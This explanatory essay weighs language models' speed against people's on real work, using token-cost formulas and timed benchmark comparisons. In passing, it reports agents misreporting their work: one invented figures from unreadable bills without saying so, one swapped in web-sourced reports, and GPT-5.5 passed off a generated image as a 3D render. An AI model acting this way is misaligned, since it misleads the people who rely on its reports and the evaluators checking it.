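# Is speed the main advantage of language models over people, and what happens when many fast models are deployed together?

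## What does it mean to say that a language model's advantage is speed?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, and it can then answer questions, draft letters and write computer code. With tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, it can also work as an *agent*, taking an action, reading the result and then taking the next action, until it stops. People did all this work before language models existed, and many still do it well. One argument for giving the work to a model is that the model is faster, and that its speed matters more than any difference in quality. But a fast program is also easy to run in large numbers, and many fast systems running at once may cause trouble that none of them would cause alone.

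The first example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* is a small programming job, writing a script that takes a matrix typed as "[1,2],[3,4],[5,6]" and prints it with its rows and columns swapped. Models read and write in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. A sample usage record in the guide lists 1,186 tokens of output, which we can use as an estimate for this job. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that rate, the model finishes in 34 seconds. If a programmer who starts at the same moment needs ten minutes, and both scripts work, the model is about 18 times as fast.

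That ratio leaves out most of what would matter to an employer, including whether someone still has to read the script, how many scripts the employer needs and how soon, and the price.

### Five things that go by the name of speed

*Latency* is the time one task takes from request to finished result, here 34 seconds against ten minutes. A model that writes tokens quickly can still finish late because it takes more steps, waits for programs to run or pursues a wrong approach. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a coding agent took an average of 163 seconds per programming task, but 130 seconds when the project contained a file of instructions for agents. Tasks done by operating a computer through its screen take longer. In simulations for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model needed roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 and scored lower.

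*Throughput* is the number of tasks finished per unit of time by all the running copies together. Suppose the employer needs ten thousand small scripts. One programmer, at ten minutes each, would need about 1,670 hours, which is most of a working year. A thousand copies of the model would finish in under six minutes. That is about 18,000 times faster, but latency accounts for a factor of only 18. The other factor of a thousand comes from the *number of copies*, and an employer who could hire a thousand programmers would cancel it. When people are impressed by how much a model produces in an afternoon, the reason is often the number of copies.

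*Round-the-clock availability* adds a smaller factor. A week has 168 hours and a usual working week has 40, so a model that runs continuously can do about four times as much in a week at the same latency. But an available model may not keep working. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. On the longest request for each task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of three tenths of the period. GPT-6 Astra ran for much closer to the requested time, though in 14 of the 158 runs that they could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then wait.

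*Price per task* can fall with no gain in speed. On the Aider coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). Those are prices for attempts, which can differ considerably from the price of work a person keeps. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, the median cost of 100 lines that made it into the project was $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything ("vibe coding") and $0.92 when person and agent shared the writing. Those lines took 10.7 and 5.5 minutes, respectively. The times are rough because they omit any coding the person did before or after the session, but they show that having the agent write nearly everything need not be faster overall, even though it writes faster than a person.

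### How a model writes

A language model is a *predictor*, a system that outputs its best guess at a continuation, an answer or a future value. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one and adds it to the text the model uses to predict the next token. Models make these predictions more accurately than people, not just faster, as the post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reported in 2022. This is only weak evidence of how models compare with people at useful work, because people aren't employed to predict tokens.

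A language model reads faster than it writes. It processes all the tokens of a request in parallel, but it must write its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, from memory. Epoch AI uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to move them all, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, in a batch.

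Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the simplest case, a model on a single chip, as a formula:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the calculations the chip can do per second. The left-hand term is the time for fetching and the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic. While fetching takes longer than arithmetic, the operator can add requests without slowing anyone down, and the cost per token falls. Once arithmetic takes longer, each new request slows everyone down and the cost per token stops falling. Epoch AI puts the turning point for its rack at about 870 users with requests of 8,000 tokens, and at 130 users with requests of 25,000.

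An operator can also spread one model over more chips, so that each has less data to fetch from memory. The chips must then exchange results at every layer of the model, and beyond some number of chips, this adds more time than the split saves. Erdil uses this tradeoff to calculate a maximum speed for given hardware, which more spending cannot raise. In his simplified model, running at that speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting, so the speed a user sees is partly a commercial choice.

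Much of what a model writes never reaches the user. *Reasoning models* produce tokens in which they break the problem down and try approaches before they write the answer. This helps because the model does a limited amount of computation per token, so more tokens allow more computation, and later steps can build on earlier ones. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem, and it bills them as output. In the sample record, they make up 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens. At 35 tokens a second, the visible script would take under five seconds and the hidden reasoning about 29 seconds. The proportion of reasoning can be excessive. In the forum post *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a user of an older model, o4-mini, found that a four-token "Hello, world!" had taken 192 reasoning tokens.

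Users can turn a model's reasoning effort up or down. OpenAI recommends its lowest effort setting for voice and quick lookups, and its highest for work such as security review, where a long wait is acceptable. The same model can therefore be fast or careful, so any measurement of its speed needs to include the effort setting.

### Why there can be thousands of copies

A trained model is a file of weights that any suitable group of chips can load. Epoch AI points out in *Train once, deploy many* that training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running an instance takes only a few dozen. If a training run used 30,000 chips, those chips could later run 1,000 instances at 30 chips each, and each instance handles many requests at once. From the outside, each request looks like a separate worker, so "copy" here means one independent stream of work. People can't be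 copied this way, and a second programmer takes as many years to train as the first.

Many copies of a model can run at once, but the supply of chips limits the number. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for very long requests. That would be enough to run about 14 million to 570 million copies at 35 tokens a second each. Capacity for agents' work has since grown quickly, 4.6-fold in a year according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that longer reasoning takes more computation per request, so a developer can serve fewer copies at once.

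### What counts as a good result

*Accuracy* is the share of results that are correct by a fixed standard. If a model writes 100 functions and 90 return the right values, its accuracy is 90%. *Quality* covers everything else that makes a result valuable. A script that swaps rows and columns correctly is accurate, but its quality is poor if no colleague can follow the code.

A *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. For example, the coding agent in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* can rerun a project's tests until its code passes. The *acceptance rate* is the share of results that a competent reviewer would use as they are, and it can be far lower than the share that an automatic checker accepts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed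 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that their projects had in fact adopted, and the figure of about half is adjusted for this strictness. They rejected some changes for style and others because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else.

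The agents in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and unlike a programmer, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Newer models still fall short of people on some work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on their own organisation's regular tasks by the standards they set for staff, and the leading models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models the following month, and none met the standard for an employee.

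A *time budget* is the time that a person or model may spend on a task before someone scores the result, such as one hour each for the matrix script. A model may not use all the time it gets. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times as long and Fable 5.1 not quite twice as long. *Repeated sampling*, the simplest way to use speed to improve accuracy, means making many independent attempts at one task and keeping one that passes a check. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* describes a small version that OpenAI built into Codex, which can give a user several answers to one request to choose from.

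### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

*Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, lists speed as one of four possible advantages of AI over people. *Speed* means doing a task sooner than a person could. *Scale* means doing it in millions of places at once, as when software picks an advertisement for every visitor to every website. *Scope* means handling a wide range of tasks. A chatbot may write worse code than a good programmer and worse verse than a good poet, but no single person covers as many subjects and languages. *Sophistication* means weighing more factors than a person can, as do chess programs and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

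They write that accuracy "isn't the differentiator". A system has to be good enough, but whether anyone uses it then depends on one of the four advantages. Their clearest case for speed is sharpening blurry images. A person with the right software and enough time can fill in fine detail, but not while the video is playing. By contrast, suggested replies to text messages save almost no time, because a short message takes seconds to type, and they make the reply a little less sincere.

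The essay offers examples but no measurements, and its categories don't match everyday usage. It puts latency under speed and copies under scale, though most people would call both "fast". The list omits price, though a firm might well choose a slow, narrow model because it was cheap. Sophistication is also hard to reconcile with the remark about accuracy, because a chess program that considers more positions wins more games, and those better results are the reason to use it. An earlier post on Schneier on Security (2024) distinguished speed from sophistication by field, with trading programs mattering because they are faster than people, and chess and Go programs because their strategies are more sophisticated. Language models do so many kinds of work that both advantages may apply to them.

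### Three claims to test

*People and firms use language models because they are fast.* Users who knowingly accept a slower model for better answers would count against this claim, and so would firms that keep using a model even when checking its work takes up all the time it saved. OpenAI already sells a slower model, gpt-5.5-pro, for hard problems "that can tolerate more latency", so at least some customers will wait for quality, though this doesn't show how many. The cleanest experiment would slow a model to a programmer's pace without changing its price or answers, and count the users who left.

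*People with unlimited time do as well or better.* If this is true, a model's advantage is mostly the time it saves, which would support the claim about adoption. Nobody has unlimited time, so a practical test gives people a long time limit and looks for the point where their scores stop rising. The claim is false for any kind of task on which skilled people, with ample time and ordinary tools, level off below the model's score. The result also depends on which people are tested, since a model may do better than the average programmer but worse than a specialist. If people cannot finish a task at all, their speed on it cannot be compared with the model's.

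*Many fast systems acting at once bring risks that no single one has.* This claim requires the systems to interact in some way, because a thousand copies making about a thousand times as many mistakes as one only multiplies an existing risk. The systems might have *correlated errors*, mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same cases, so that one fails to catch what another got wrong. They might create a *feedback loop*, in which their outputs change the data or prices they react to next. Or they might produce more than the people responsible can read. It would count against the claim if harm grew only in proportion to the number of systems, or if one system running alone did the same kind of damage. If the same number of slow systems did just as much harm, the danger would come from the number of systems, and slowing them down would not remove it.

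## How much faster are models on the same work, and how good is the result?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes about 48 tokens a second at its "high" effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. That is about 2,160 words a minute, at three quarters of a word per token. Assuming round figures of 50 words a minute for an ordinary typist and 250 for a reader of plain prose, the model writes about 43 times as fast as the typist and almost nine times as fast as the reader reads.

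Most work involves more than typing, though, and models have a smaller speed advantage on whole tasks. In studies that timed both people and models on whole tasks, the models were mostly between one and 13 times as fast, and their work was usually worse.

### Why writing speed predicts so little

Artificial Analysis also times Astra on the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from tests of office work, science, coding and factual knowledge.

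| Effort setting | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Max | 45 | 19.2 | 57 |

Astra writes at nearly the same rate at every setting. It takes six times as long at the top setting as at the bottom mainly because it writes five times as much. The gains from extra time also shrink at higher settings. Going from low to medium doubles the time and adds nine points, while going from high to max more than doubles the time and adds two.

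OpenAI reports that Astra takes 40 minutes per task on *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of 108 tasks done through a computer screen. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, picking the right amounts out of receipts and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. It must also deal with an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so Astra is about 2.4 times as fast, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 75 minutes, is only about 1.3 times as fast.

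An agent spends much of its time on such work doing things other than writing. In XLANG Lab's own runs, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 37,100 tokens per task, which would take only 13 minutes at Astra's speed. It also has to take screenshots and wait for programs to respond, and waiting made up 14% of the actions XLANG Lab analysed.

Even the factor of 2.4 is probably too high. OpenAI's simulations used only the tasks that work without an internet connection, while the 1.6 hours comes from annotators' estimates for the full set. More importantly, Astra's score of 72.6% is partial credit. In XLANG Lab's runs, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. A person has filed the claim after 1.6 hours, but somebody may still have to fix the one the model produces in 40 minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the long tasks, where there was most time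 to save. They completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

### What it costs to halve the errors

Epoch AI measured this tradeoff on three tests, using models released between 2023 and May 2025. For each test, it kept only the models that no other model beat on both speed and accuracy, and fitted a line through them. Halving the error rate went with a runtime 6.0 times as long on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The factor was 2.8 on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition, and 1.7 on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems. If k is the factor for a test, the fitted line amounts to this formula:

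new runtime / old runtime = k ^ log₂(old error rate / new error rate)

Cutting wrong answers from 64% to 16% takes two halvings, so the formula gives a runtime 36 times as long on GPQA Diamond, about eight times as long on the mock competition and about three times as long on MATH Level 5. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 6.1 seconds per GPQA question and got 64% right, while an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 61.2 seconds and got 84% right.

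So a claim that a model is ten times as fast as a person means little unless it also gives the accuracy. The exact factors are less certain than the general pattern, because each line is based on only 8 to 12 models. The 90% range for GPQA Diamond, for example, is 5.3 to 11.3. The tests also consist of single questions with short answers, but agents seem to follow a similar curve on long tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks using 37,000 tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.5% using about 225,000.

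The tradeoff applies to models available at the same time, and newer ones can be faster without doing worse work. In a September 2026 test by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs of coding tasks. Fable 5.1 took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, compared with 9.7 for Opus 5, and cost less. Customers can also pay for speed, as with OpenAI's "fast mode" for Astra, which runs up to twice as fast for twice the price.

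### Freelancers and agents on the same 16 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, is the most direct comparison of people and agents. The researchers chose 16 tasks, from checking attendance records to designing a company's web page, to represent five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, they hired three freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Four agent systems then attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 48 human runs and 64 agent runs. Programs checked the results at several points in each task.

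The agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers. Because an agent that gives up early also looks fast, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the tasks that both sides had completed. The agents still took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Those averages include tasks the agent got wrong and leave out the cost of checking the work.

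The agents got many tasks wrong, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to spot. One task involved copying figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the freelancers found trivial. An agent that could not read the images made up plausible figures and entered them without saying so. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other reports to use instead. The freelancers sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

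Inventing figures takes almost no time, so an agent that does it looks faster at the work than it is. Comparing only completed tasks removes most of this distortion, but the factor of 8.5 then applies only to tasks the agents could do. An employer can't use it to work out how many such tasks there are.

Stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), so the quality gap the study found has probably narrowed. The speed ratio could have moved either way, because newer models reach a given accuracy faster but may use the time saved to reason for longer. The comparison with freelancers may also overstate the agents' speed advantage, since a freelancer sees the files for the first time and an employee who already knew them might finish sooner.

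The freelancers could use any software they liked, and they used AI tools in 24.5% of their runs. In three quarters of these runs, they used AI to help with a particular step, such as asking ChatGPT for logo ideas, and were 24.3% faster than those who worked without AI. In the remaining quarter, they handed the whole task to AI, then reviewed and debugged its output, and were 17.7% slower than those who worked without AI.

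The evidence for that contrast is limited. The percentages imply about nine runs in which workers used AI as an aid and only about three in which they handed over the whole task. The workers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the less expert ones were more likely to hand everything over. If so, some of them would have been slow anyway. Still, the slowdown shows how an agent can finish in a fraction of the time a person takes, while the person using it finishes later than someone working alone.

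The agent Manus failed a data analysis task because it could not find the right files. In one trial, a person gathered the files first, and Manus then completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Office work against junior staff

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, made a larger comparison at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They collected 100 requests for documents, spreadsheets and slides that an office might give to an assistant or an intern. Twenty junior workers did the tasks without AI, with at least two workers on each task. A program scored every file. Files that failed a basic usability check, such as whether they opened, got zero. For the rest, the program added points for each requirement met, subtracted points for unintended damage, and divided the result by the maximum possible score.

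| Worker | Score out of 100 | Hours per task | Speed relative to people | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior workers | 27.8 | 2.32 | 1 | $6.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 0.52 | 4.5 | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 0.19 | 12.0 | $0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 0.39 | 6.0 | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 0.18 | 12.6 | $0.61 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 2.28 | 1.0 | $1.76 |

All five models were cheaper than the junior workers but scored lower. Four were also much faster, while MiniMax M3 took about as long as the workers and scored half as high. Slower models did not reliably do better work. GLM-5.2 took nearly three times as long as Qwen3.7-Plus and scored less than half a point more. The junior workers also did poorly, scoring zero on 29% of the tasks, compared with 38% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 51% for MiniMax M3.

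For quality, Zhou and colleagues used the best human submission for each task, which widens the gap between people and models. For time, they averaged the two shortest human attempts, which makes the models' lead in speed look smaller. The best submission didn't necessarily come from one of the fastest workers, so the first row of the table may combine one person's quality with other people's speed. The human cost is an estimated market price rather than a wage, and it works out at about $3 an hour. The models' price advantage would be much larger in a country with higher pay. All the models are Chinese, and the leading American ones might have come closer to the human score.

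### Freelance projects that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index applies a higher standard by testing whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

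When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives the score as 15.8%, probably because the earlier figure covered fewer projects. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240.

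Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in late July at 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since then, so the best current models can probably do better.

Better models do not account for all of the rise. In October, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. In July, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent played a demanding client, sending work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. These changes made the test more like the way people use agents, but also made attempts more expensive. The median project had earned its freelancer $200, so a Fable 5 run that reached its limit would cost three quarters of that, whether or not the client accepted the result.

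The index also doesn't give a ratio of speeds. An agent may take up to 24 hours on a project, while the median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and the average one 28.9. The freelancers reported these times themselves, so agents would look faster by comparison if freelancers rounded up or counted hours spent waiting. Even so, the Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish some coding and digital art in minutes when a person would need hours. But they still fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. The models' success did not fall as the human time rose, unlike in XLANG Lab's and Baidu's tests, so the length of a job was a poor guide to whether an agent could do it.

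Newer models also fabricated work. One client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that could not have produced it. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the work, the agent put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. A buyer who relied on such an automatic check would have overestimated the automation rate by a factor of nearly three.

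Even the human evaluators see only work that comes with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests, including OpenAI's GDPval, and found that the tasks were well defined and largely self-contained. The index, for instance, leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client. Someone who has to work out what a client wants, and adjust when the client changes their mind, may spend much of the week on work that isn't timed in any of these comparisons.

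## How much of the speed is left after someone checks the work?

On office tasks that take an experienced professional almost seven hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a result in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast. But a professional who asked GPT-5 for a first attempt, checked it, and redid the task whenever the attempt wasn't good enough would be only 1.12 times as fast as one who never used the model. OpenAI researchers calculated both figures in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Checking and redoing the work account for almost all of the difference, and may also be why the freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI finished later than those who worked without it.

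### What GDPval compares

GDPval tests office work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI released 220 of them. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, describes several of the released tasks. In one, an auditor gets a spreadsheet of a bank's financial-crime figures for two quarters, works out how many rows to test, and picks a sample that covers certain countries, past problem areas and unusually large changes. In another, a sound technician designs an in-ear monitoring system for a band's two singers for under $3,000, with a wiring diagram and a full list of costs.

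Experts from the same occupation then ranked the model's files against the professional's without being told which were which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Some graders may have guessed which files came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed in 29% of cases, so a model's win rate depends partly on who grades it.

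### The saving formula

Call the professional's time on a task H, the model's time M, the review time R and the acceptance rate w. Asking for one attempt and reviewing it takes M + R. With probability w, the attempt is good enough and the task is finished. Otherwise the professional does the task by hand and spends H as well. The average time per task is therefore M + R + (1 − w) × H, and dividing H by that average gives the speed-up:

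speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

The professionals reported an average of 404 minutes for H, and OpenAI's software recorded an average of 109 minutes for R. Patwardhan and colleagues set w to the share of comparisons in which graders preferred GPT-5's work, which was 39%. M is about 4.5 minutes (404 divided by 90). The average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That saves 44 minutes out of 404, a speed-up of 1.12.

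Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The professional needs 1/w attempts on average, and each takes M + R, so the total time is (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. They did the same calculations for money, valuing people's time at the median wage for each occupation.

| Model | Win rate | Model alone: speed | Model alone: cost | One try: speed | One try: cost | Repeated tries: speed | Repeated tries: cost |
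|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 5,172x | 0.87x | 0.90x | 0.46x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1,265x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 480x | 1.08x | 1.13x | 1.28x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 474x | 1.12x | 1.18x | 1.39x | 1.63x |

The faster a model was, the less useful it was. GPT-4o was more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but a professional who relied on it would take longer than one working alone.

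### When a first attempt is worth asking for

Using the model saves time when M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H. Rearranging gives a break-even rule:

w > (M + R) / H

Asking for an attempt always takes M + R and saves H with probability w, so it saves time on average only if w is greater than (M + R) / H. For GPT-5 that ratio is 113.5 / 404, so the model has to produce acceptable work at least 28% of the time. GPT-4o's rate of 12.5% was far below that, and o4-mini's 29.1% was just high enough.

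The same rule applies after a failed attempt, because the professional faces the same choice again about whether to ask the model. Retrying therefore increases whatever time a single attempt saves or loses on average. It raises GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.39 and lowers GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46.

The rule also gives a rough limit on how long running an agent and checking its work can take when its success rate is low. Claude Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project takes a freelancer 11.5 hours. The freelancer would save time on that project only if running the agent and checking its work took less than 1.8 hours in total, which is 15.8% of 11.5 hours.

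### What a faster model would add

The averages in the GDPval study let readers calculate what different improvements to GPT-5 would have been worth, assuming the model gets one try and nothing else changes.

| Change | Minutes per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 1.12 |
| The model answers instantly | 355 | 1.14 |
| Review takes half as long | 305 | 1.32 |
| Acceptance rate rises from 39% to 70% | 235 | 1.72 |

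If GPT-5 had responded instantly, it would have saved another four and a half minutes. A professional can already save that time by doing something else while the model runs, so the saving depends little on the model's speed.

Each extra percentage point of acceptance saves 1% of H, or about four minutes, which is nearly as long as GPT-5 spends on a whole task. Letting the model run twice as long would therefore be worthwhile if it made the work acceptable even two percentage points more often. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points just by instructing it to convert its documents to images and check them for formatting errors before handing them over. By the formula, that saves about 20 minutes of a professional's time per task.

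### The newest scores

GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Arora. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The following table applies the formula to these scores, using GPT-5's values for M and R because the newer announcements don't include any.

| Acceptance rate | Model with that score | One try | Repeated tries |
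|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0% | GPT-5 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 67.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.65 | 2.40 |
| 70.9% | GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 2.52 |
| 80.3% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.09 | 2.86 |
| 84.9% | GPT-5.5 | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| 100% | None | 3.56 | 3.56 |

So better output from the models more than doubled the speed-up within about seven months. Making GPT-5 faster, by any amount, could not have done that. Even if every attempt were good enough, a professional who still spent 109 minutes checking each one would be at most about 3.6 times as fast (last row). With GPT-5, redoing failed tasks took 68% of the total time and review took 30%. With GPT-5.5, review took 62%, so shorter checks would now help more than further gains in quality.

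The newer scores include ties as well as wins, while Patwardhan and colleagues define w as wins only, so some of the rise may come from the change in definition. Including ties probably suits employers better, because they can use work that is as good as a professional's. The newer models may also take longer than GPT-5 did. If GPT-5.5 needed 40 minutes per task and the professional waited for it, the speed-up from one try would be 1.9 instead of 2.3.

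Since April, OpenAI has reported a different kind of score. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's adaptation of the GDPval tasks, which uses Elo, the rating system from chess. Elo ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a model's work matches a professional's. They also suggest that newer models aren't always better at this work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and took only 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45. The order of the models can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's own GDPval scores put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but *GPT 5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* points out that GDPval-AA put Opus well ahead, by 1,753 to 1,674.

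The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, on banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) uses harder tasks from fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. Neither score is an acceptance rate, so they can't be used directly in the formula. But a firm that used 84.9% for w could easily end up on the wrong side of the break-even point if its work resembled the *GDPx* tasks.

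### How reliable the inputs are

Patwardhan and colleagues point out several ways their formula is biased against the model. It counts the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the time spent reviewing the professional's, although professionals usually check their own work or have a supervisor do it. If each professional's file also took 109 minutes to review, GPT-5's speed-up from one try would rise from 1.12 to about 1.20.

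The formula also treats a second attempt as no better than the first. But a professional who has read the first attempt can tell the model what to fix, and will probably check the next version faster. Suppose the second attempt succeeds half the time and takes half as long to review. Allowing two attempts then gives a speed-up of 1.48, compared with 1.21 if the second is no better and no faster to check.

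However, the figure of 1.39 for repeated tries may be too high, because it is based on a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Real tasks differ, and a model that can't handle a particular kind of file will probably fail on it again. The professional may then review several failed attempts before giving up and doing the work by hand.

The largest uncertainty is over what counts as acceptable, because work that loses a comparison to an expert's may still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of the model's results that had lost, they rated only 29% as bad or catastrophic. They judged about half to be usable but worse than the professional's work, and preferred the model's version in the remaining 23%. If an employer accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic results, GPT-5's acceptance rate would be about 82% and its speed-up about 2.2. A firm that accepts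 adequate work therefore gets much more from the model than one that insists on expert quality.

The estimate of review time could be too high or too low. Graders had to rank files and write detailed justifications, which takes longer than deciding whether to use one. But they also had a professional's version to compare with, which somebody checking a model's work at the office usually won't have. The paper also gives two averages for the human time on the same 220 tasks, 6.7 hours in the calculation and 9.5 hours in a summary elsewhere. With the longer time, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 1.24 and the break-even acceptance rate would fall to 20%.

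The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's instructions are unusually complete, down to where to find data in the attached files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to an average of 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 saved only 44 minutes per task, so a professional who spent an extra 44 minutes writing the full instructions would save no time.

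### Errors that get past the reviewer

These calculations all assume that the reviewer notices when a result isn't good enough. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, that is roughly one in 55 of all its results.

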